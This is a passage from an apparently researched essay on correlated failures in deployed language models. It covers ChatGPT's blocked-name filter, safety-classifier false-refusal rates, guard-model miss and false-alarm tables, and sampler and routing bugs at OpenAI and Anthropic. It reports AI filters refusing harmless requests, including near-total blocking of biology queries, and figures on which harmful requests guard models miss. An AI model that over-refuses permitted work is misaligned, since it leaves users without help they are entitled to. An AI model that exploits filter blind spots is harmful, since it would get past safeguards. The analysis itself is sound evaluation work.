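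As with shared watermark errors, a test of average quality would probably have missed the problem, because few requests are likely to contain one of the names.

The block also affected users who were not asking about the six men. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings and found that ChatGPT would not acknowledge the name.

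A filter on names can also end a chat when the user has never typed a listed name, because ChatGPT may open a web page that contains one. Ars Technica expected its own article to have this effect, and the user would have no way of knowing which word was responsible.

Some newer filters can also react to text that the user did not write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. A document shared by many employees of one company could therefore cause the same false refusal for all of them, even if they asked different questions.

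### What OpenAI confirmed and what journalists inferred

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said of David Mayer's name that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), OpenAI said the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection but declined to discuss the circumstances. It did not comment on individual cases, so it left the other five names unexplained.

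When the newspaper asked ChatGPT about the problem after the fix, the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. A filter outside the model can stop its answers without giving it any information about why.

The rest is inference, including the common description of the filter as a hard-coded list. Ars Technica suggested that the list began with Hood, who threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery. It reported that OpenAI settled the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and found that his name stopped ChatGPT in mid-2023. Turley had also complained publicly about an invented allegation of sexual harassment, and Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted.

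Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was speculating like everyone else. The explanation fits some of the six names better than others. Zittrain said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him, and nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him.

404 Media also tested whether the errors were connected to The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by Turley and Zittrain. It entered the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cites, and none caused an error.

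The blocked name "David Mayer" may have referred to a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used the name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted the professor's travel, payments and correspondence for years. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

### How often do deployed filters refuse harmless requests?

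*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, reports that the company's first system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop. But the 0.05% includes every flagged query, some of which may have been harmful, so it is an upper limit on false refusals that month.

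The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the reduction from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate designs flagged even fewer queries (0.038% and 0.036%) but took more compute to run.

At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce up to 500 false refusals a day, or about 180,000 a year. If these fell at random, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every 100 days. If they all fell on 1,000 people in a sensitive profession who each send 20 requests a day, each would get one every two days, even though the service's average rate would be the same.

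A low average trigger rate can hide near-total blocking in one subject, as it did with Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and had expected many false positives as a result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

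Many of the affected users still got an answer, because the Claude apps normally send a blocked Fable request to a less capable Opus model. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but the results suggest that a fallback can give users a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. API customers get the fallback only if they set it up.

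### Do different guard models make the same mistakes?

Guard models have much higher false-alarm rates in published tests, mainly because researchers choose harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Hu tested four open guards on the same items from six collections, each with about 100 harmless and 100 harmful items.

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
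| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The two guards with the fewest false alarms missed the most harmful items, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. A harmful request that a filter misses in one product may also get through wherever else developers use that filter.

This trade-off persists in newer guards. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. But Llama Guard 4 was clearly worse than the larger Qwen3Guard at detecting harm. The paper's own guard flagged 9.8% of the harmless items and came close to the larger Qwen3Guard at detecting harm.

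Hu released every guard's decision on every item but did not report how often the guards' false alarms coincide. Each guard's total number of false alarms still limits the possible overlap. Even if Aegis flagged every harmless item that ShieldGemma did, ShieldGemma would have allowed about four fifths of the harmless items that Aegis flagged. The correlation between the two guards' failures on harmless items therefore can't exceed about 0.41, and most people whom Aegis wrongly blocked could have used ShieldGemma without being blocked. Guards with similar false-alarm rates, such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, could overlap much more.

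A provider can also use a general-purpose model as a filter by giving it suitable instructions, but those instructions are then another component that all customers share. With Hu's standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in a test called XSTest. Rewording the instructions reduced this to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced it to 33%. Such a change would affect how the filter treats every customer's requests, even if the provider's policy stayed the same.

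### Who gets the false refusals?

A word list flags harmless text and misses hate speech at different rates in different languages because its coverage varies. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested several filters, including a word list, on hate speech and on harmless texts that resemble it. The word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts in English and 41.5% in Mandarin, but only 4.3% in Arabic, where it also missed all the implicit hate speech.

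One of the filters also flagged about 65% of counter-speech, which argues against hate, and 52% of texts with slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Someone who regularly writes such texts would have them flagged repeatedly. These were deliberately difficult cases, though, and the study used the guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to a language model.

Dialect may have a similar effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text that resembled African American English, even when it did not mention race. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) measured a related problem in emotion classifiers. One classifier's false-positive rate was 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. The best-performing models tended to falsely detect anger and disgust.

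A safety filter with the same bias would affect a speaker of the dialect across conversations, since people do not change how they write with every request. But the evidence does not establish that deployed filters do this. Hu's tests cover only English and do not break down the results by dialect, and none of these studies followed the same people as they used an assistant.

The effect on certain professions is better documented, because the companies acknowledge it. OpenAI warned that its monitoring could affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research. Many of these blocks are intentional, since the same knowledge can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. A scientist with a harmless project still gets refusals or weaker answers, and switching to another company helps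 only if that company's filter doesn't restrict the same requests.

### Correcting a filter for everyone

A provider can correct a central filter quickly. ChatGPT could output the name "David Mayer" again within about a week of the first questions about it on Reddit. But a developer who has downloaded a guard model will keep getting its errors until they replace the model.

Retraining a classifier takes longer than deleting a name. For Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define allowed and blocked biology content, consulting experts and training a new classifier. It announced the result on August 7, 2026, about two months after the model's release. In its tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic updated its own apps and platform first, and customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait.

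In September, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter (*Made with Fable 5.1*). Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows the new model to search for software vulnerabilities. Complaints may have encouraged the changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

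A central update can introduce new errors as widely as it removes old ones, so the provider needs to test a new filter on both harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content.

Quick correction also depends on whether the provider considers the block a mistake. When OpenAI restored "David Mayer", the other five names still stopped ChatGPT, and Hood's had done so since at least mid-2023. Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in cybersecurity, and that it is still working to reduce false positives.

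## What happened when the token-selection step broke in production?

Only some requests trigger a safety filter, but every answer passes through the step that selects its tokens. Token selection failed at OpenAI in February 2024 and at Anthropic in August and September 2025. Both failures resemble an experiment on real users, because the models' weights stayed the same while faulty code changed how the system turned their calculations into text. Both companies had changed their code to improve the service and did not mean to alter the answers.

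### ChatGPT on February 20, 2024

On a Tuesday evening, ChatGPT began sending some people meaningless sentences. 404 Media quoted a reply containing the words "any medical today to the field of data".

OpenAI announced at 11:40 p.m. that it was investigating (its status page doesn't give a time zone). Seven minutes later it had identified the problem, and by 12:59 a.m. it was monitoring, which suggests that a fix was in place. It declared ChatGPT back to normal at 7:14 a.m. OpenAI knew about the fault for at least the 79 minutes between the first notice and the start of monitoring, but the timeline can't be used to measure how long users were exposed to it because it doesn't show when the first bad answer went out.

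According to OpenAI, an optimisation introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI described the chosen numbers as "slightly wrong". A token's number is only its position in a list, so a slightly wrong number can stand for an unrelated word. Each wrong word also becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes it hard for the answer to become coherent again.

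OpenAI's explanation leaves out how many people received nonsense, what share of answers was affected and which GPUs were involved. It also doesn't make clear whether the kernels calculated the wrong probabilities or picked the wrong tokens from correct ones. Without a failure rate for each group of servers, nobody outside the company can calculate how strongly the failures were correlated.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

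Anthropic published much more about its own failure. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and customers can use the model directly or through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three separate bugs, two of which affected token selection.

| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Platforms |
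|---|---|---|
| The sampler lost likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, August 25 to September 4; probably some Opus 3 requests, until September 12; possibly some Sonnet 4 requests | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |
| Rare tokens received high probabilities | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5; first fix on September 4, last on September 18 | Mostly Anthropic's own service, rarely Bedrock and Vertex AI |

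The often-quoted figure of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests refers to the third bug, a routing error unrelated to token selection. The system sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The peak on Bedrock was 0.18%. Anthropic gave no such figures for the two token-selection bugs, so their scale is unknown.

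### How the sampler lost the likeliest token

Claude used top-p sampling, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so it excluded only the least likely 1% or 0.1% of the distribution. Finding the cut-off requires ranking tokens by probability, which is slow for a large model because dozens of chips each calculate part of the result.

An exact top-k operation always finds the k most likely tokens, while an approximate one is faster but can miss some. One simple approximate method splits the vocabulary into groups and keeps the most likely token in each. This always keeps the most likely token overall and loses only tokens that share a group with a more likely one. Anthropic had accepted errors of this kind among improbable tokens, where they should hardly affect the text.

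The first sign of trouble came in December 2024, when the sampler occasionally dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. Anthropic added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. Its models calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, which hold two or three significant digits, but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time and leave others at 16.

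Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. The closest value that the 16-bit format can store is about 0.4004. If one operation finds the highest probability at 32-bit precision, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, the most likely token is dropped even though it should always be kept.

In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in how the compiler handled the approximate top-k operation. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could discard the most likely tokens. Like the missing value behind the CrowdStrike outage, this bug did little harm until a later change exposed it.

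Dropping the most likely token has the same effect as a format rule that forbids it, and the damage is greatest when that token has nearly all the probability. If "4" has a probability of 99.9% after "2 + 2 =", almost every remaining token is wrong.

Anthropic confirmed the bug only in Haiku 3.5. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 after users' complaints matched the symptoms. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The dates are slightly uncertain because Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the Haiku problem from August 26 to September 5.

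### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

The other token-selection fault came from a misconfiguration of TPU servers on August 25. An optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Unlike the compiler bug, which discarded good candidates from an otherwise sound distribution, this fault made the next-token distribution itself wrong, so a perfect sampler would have produced the same mistakes.

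Anthropic's first public notice probably describes this fault, since the dates match. In the notice, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025), the company blamed an update to the software that runs its models. It warned of "lower intelligence", malformed responses and trouble using tools. The period it gave for Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

### Which answers failed together?

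ChatGPT's name filter failed every time someone entered a listed name. Claude's compiler bug was far less predictable. McAllister reports that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. These failures clustered by hardware, software version and date, but not by prompt.

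Because of this, the failure correlation ρ depends heavily on which answers are compared. Suppose one request in ten goes to faulty servers, and 5% of their answers are corrupted. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%. If the system assigns every request to a server at random, failures for two different users are independent, even if they asked the same question. But two messages sent to the same group of servers both fail 0.025% of the time, which is ten times the rate for independent failures. In that case, ρ is about 0.045.

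Such clustering can concentrate the harm on a few people. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the routing bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some of them would have had many.

The fault also correlates failures between unrelated users whose answers come from the same day. In the earlier example of a service with a million answers and 1,000 failures a day, the fault above adds 5,000 failures on each day it lasts. If it lasts ten days in a year, two answers from the same day have a failure correlation of about 0.0006 when measured over the whole year. Even this small correlation reflects ten days with six times the usual number of failures.

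Retrying a prompt was therefore more likely to help than it would be with a fixed-key Gumbel-max watermark. A second attempt might succeed even on the same server, because the batch had changed.

Neither token-selection bug affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic's varied infrastructure limited the spread, as advocates of software diversity would expect, though the company did not explain which difference protected those customers. The variety also slowed the diagnosis, because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Users' complaints therefore contradicted one another and did not point to a single cause. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, whom InfoQ quotes, wondered whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers. A single platform would have made the faults easier to find, but could also have exposed every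 customer to them.

### Why benchmarks and small trials missed the faults

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and released them to small groups of users first. CrowdStrike had skipped the small release, which would have revealed its bug at once because the bug crashed machines. A language model, however, keeps generating text after it picks a bad word, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right.

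Rare faults are also hard to detect with such tests because scores vary by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally answers 90% of them correctly, and a fault ruins one answer in 200. The expected score falls to about 89.6%, but chance alone moves the score by about one percentage point. Reliably telling the faulty version from the normal one would take about 70,000 answers from each.

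A small trial has the same weakness. If users give 1% of answers a thumbs-down and the trial covers 10,000 answers, the provider should expect about 100 complaints, give or take ten. A fault that corrupts one answer in a thousand adds at most ten more. The trial would need roughly 160,000 answers, plus as many from the old version, to detect the difference reliably. A trial on lightly loaded servers might also never produce the batch sizes that trigger the bug.

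Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its routing. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

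Testing the sampler directly would require far fewer answers than testing the whole model. Engineers can give the sampler a set of probabilities and check that it always keeps the most likely token. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck that Anthropic apparently had no such unit tests, which check one component at a time, and that it planned to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair, but an ordinary unit test might have missed the bug. The code that triggered it on a TPU gave correct results on a conventional processor, so the test would have had to run on the production chips, at many batch sizes.

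### Exact top-k and better monitoring

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation and moved some additional calculations to 32-bit precision. The exact version had become fast enough that the change reduced efficiency only slightly. The change can slightly alter which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, so McAllister suggests that some users may want to adjust their settings.

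The company also developed evaluations that distinguish working code from broken code more reliably, and decided to run quality tests continuously in production. Testing only before release would miss a fault like the routing bug, which grew more than three weeks later after an unrelated change. A new check looks for unexpected characters in the output before an update goes live. It should catch Thai script in an English answer but can't catch a wrong English word.

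Monitoring the selection step could fill part of that gap without anyone reading a conversation. If the most likely token has an average probability of 80%, the sampler should choose it about 80% of the time. Over a million tokens, chance moves that share by only about 0.04 percentage points. A fault that drops the most likely token at one step in 200 lowers the share by 0.4 points, ten times as much. This check would not have caught the misconfigured servers, because their samplers were correctly using probabilities that were already wrong. Catching that fault requires a comparison with a trusted copy of the model.

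### Similar symptoms in 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, began sending some users gibberish on August 19, 2026. When one user asked for a PDF, Grok's reply included "planets can practical and often cheese", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* reports that the source links Grok gave another user led to websites about reinforcement learning research.

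The pattern resembles the earlier incidents. Grok's account on X was unaffected, a new session often solved the problem, and TechCrunch could not reproduce it. But the cause is unknown. The only explanation, a "rare temporary generation glitch", came from Grok's own account. Сизов (2026) notes in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* that xAI did not respond to a request for comment. xAI's status page showed no incident.

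Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links these problems to heavy load on a system that handles hundreds of millions of coding requests a day. The link to load is consistent with a fault in how the servers run the model, though several parts of the software could cause the same symptoms.

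Complaints can also follow the same pattern when token selection works perfectly. In spring 2026, Claude Code users again reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model:

- a lower default setting for how much the model reasons
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session
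- an instruction to write shorter replies, which went with a 3% drop on one evaluation

The API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and Anthropic's evaluations initially failed to reproduce it. The company has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage long enough for problems to appear.

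Other faults never make the news because they cause neither gibberish nor an error message. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 90 such silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, seen in 43.8% of cases, was normal-looking text that scored worse on benchmarks. About 19% came from numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. In one case, vLLM applied a setting to every layer of Google's Gemma 3 instead of five layers in six. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and the developers needed three months to find the cause.

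The diagnostic tool Ekka runs the suspect software beside a trusted version and compares their results at each stage. Small differences are normal at low precision, so Ekka measures how far the suspect result is from a full-precision calculation, then divides that by the trusted result's distance from the same calculation. A healthy component scores close to 1, while the faulty ones scored between 3.1 and 1,093. In tests on 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, each costing less than $30.

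Many companies run the same serving software, so an error in it can reach users of different models. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that failures in different families of open models had similar root causes, which they attribute to the software those models share. Ekka also found four new errors, all of which the developers confirmed. In one, vLLM left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, which made Gemma 3 worse at school mathematics.

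## Would a mix of mechanisms and models keep failures apart?

If one faulty component can affect everyone who depends on it, an obvious protection is to use several versions. Engineers were already doing this by the 1980s, when two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. This works best if separately written programs fail independently, and many engineers assumed they would.

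### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

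The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities often shared a fault. In one part of the task, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the geometry, not the specification.

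They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a recent repeat with AI coding agents, supports both points. It tested 48 programs, written in three languages with five coding tools. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Still, when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

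Most of that improvement came from outvoting individual mistakes. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the original average, and any two better programs could overrule it. Voting did not remove the shared mistakes. Most groups of three never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

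### What a second check adds

The same problem limits what a second safety filter can do. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. By the earlier formula for two failures, p² + ρp(1−p), both filters miss 0.25% of harmful requests if they fail independently and about 2.6% if ρ is 0.5. With that correlation, the second filter stops about half of what the first one misses, instead of 95%.

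If the filters have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂))

Adding a less similar filter therefore does not always give a lower joint miss rate than adding a more similar one. A filter that misses 20% of harmful requests, with a correlation of only 0.2, gives a joint miss rate of 2.7%, slightly worse than the 5% filter with a correlation of 0.5.

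Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

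### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a larger leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

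These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong. A tempting wrong option could attract unrelated models, just as it attracts students. Faulty questions may also explain some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) attributes some near-unanimous "errors" among 37 models to flaws in the test itself.

Votes among models show the practical effect more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and measured an average failure correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

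effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at this correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)).

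Errors overlap less in some tasks. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer records for signs of an intrusion. Only one of their 37 different false alarms came from more than one model. A model can wrongly flag any of a large number of harmless events, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

### A simulated job market

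Kim and colleagues also simulated what happens when employers use different models. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model and job description, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Mixing models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the 20% who still got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

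The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Among the markets that used models, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used one of the latest models. These models make errors that are more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy mattered more than variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could choose between them.

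### Estimating diversity from compressed text

A company that wants models with different weaknesses could test them all on questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts.

Their method uses file compression. A compressor saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two answers with a similar structure take up less space together than they do separately. If C is the size after compression, the distance between answers x and y is

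distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is 0.6. If compressing them together saved nothing, they would take up 900 bytes and the distance would be 1. To remove the effects of length and choice of characters, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distance again and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled answers' distance did not predict. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity.

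They applied the compression measure to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. Pairs that were more diverse by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The correlation between diversity and shared errors averaged −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. Differences in meaning, measured with embeddings, did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure.

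The compression measure therefore did better than semantic similarity in this test, but a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. With two stronger embedding models in the comparison, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11. The practical benefit was also modest. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

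The measure compares complete systems, so it can reflect prompts and sampling methods as well as a model's weights. Tieman and Markou did not test whether the measure would detect a shared watermark or format rule.

### Which differences remove a shared trigger?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendor names are weak evidence that two products will fail independently, because companies train on overlapping data, build on common base models and may work from the same flawed specification.

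Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested what makes failures more independent when 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, compared with at most 27% for programs from one model. Asking for a more creative solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to accept, where a backup would be most useful.

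A different method may help more than a different supplier. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of checking written reasoning. At least one method was wrong on each of 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of them.

For sampling interventions, what matters is whether a change removes the trigger that users share.

| Change | Shared flaw it can remove | Shared flaw it leaves | Main cost |
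|---|---|---|---|
| Different watermark keys | Repeated pseudorandom values | Errors in the design or the detector's settings | Weaker detection |
| Filters from different makers | Mistakes peculiar to one filter | Requests that both makers misjudge | More false refusals or more missed harm |
| Several decoding engines | Bugs in one engine | A faulty schema; the bias from blocking tokens | More software to test and repair |

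### Different watermark keys

Separate keys remove one trigger for correlated failures, since they stop two users' answers from depending on the same pseudorandom values. But a user may still get a wrong answer because the model itself makes it likely. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that no detectable watermark can keep answers fully independent when they share a key. They also show how checking M keys increases false alarms if the detection threshold stays the same. If each key has a false-alarm rate of p, the overall rate is 1 − (1 − p)^M, so 16 keys would turn a rate of 1% into about 15%.

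Changing a watermark's key fixes some detector problems but not others. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 keys on unwatermarked text with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In their reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain, the false-alarm rate averaged about 1% across keys, but some keys had much higher rates. A provider with one of those keys could replace it. With SynthID, every key exceeded the target on Python code because the detector's threshold was set using a different kind of text, so a new key would not help.

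Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for watermarks such as textGrain. If the detector flags a text only when its score would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 tries, at most one key in 200 will have a false-alarm rate above 0.5%. The stricter threshold reduces detection only slightly for most watermarks, but this limit on the share of keys with high false-alarm rates is not guaranteed for SynthID's detector.

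Providers can also test keys before using them. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and kept the best. A provider using many keys would have to find many good ones and check them again whenever it changed the tokenizer.

### Filters from different makers

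A provider that uses two filters has to decide what to do when they disagree. The table shows what would happen with WildGuard and Aegis at the error rates Hu measured, for two possible correlations between their errors.

| Rule | Harmful items missed, ρ = 0 | Harmful items missed, ρ = 0.4 | Harmless items blocked, ρ = 0 | Harmless items blocked, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the item | 1.8% | 6.5% | 29.4% | 24.1% |
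| Block only if both flag it | 25.8% | 21.1% | 2.4% | 7.7% |

WildGuard alone missed 10.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless ones, and neither rule for combining the two filters improves on both figures. Blocking whenever either filter flags an item catches more harm but refuses more harmless requests, and the provider would apply the combined rule to all its customers.

The choice of which models to combine also matters. In one set of legal tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), LLM Guard caught every harmful item in one category and none in another, where Llama Guard 4 caught 71%. Each of these two could catch items the other misses. ShieldGemma and MDJudge, which also come from different makers, caught nothing in any of the 12 categories, so combining them would not have helped.

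### Several decoding engines

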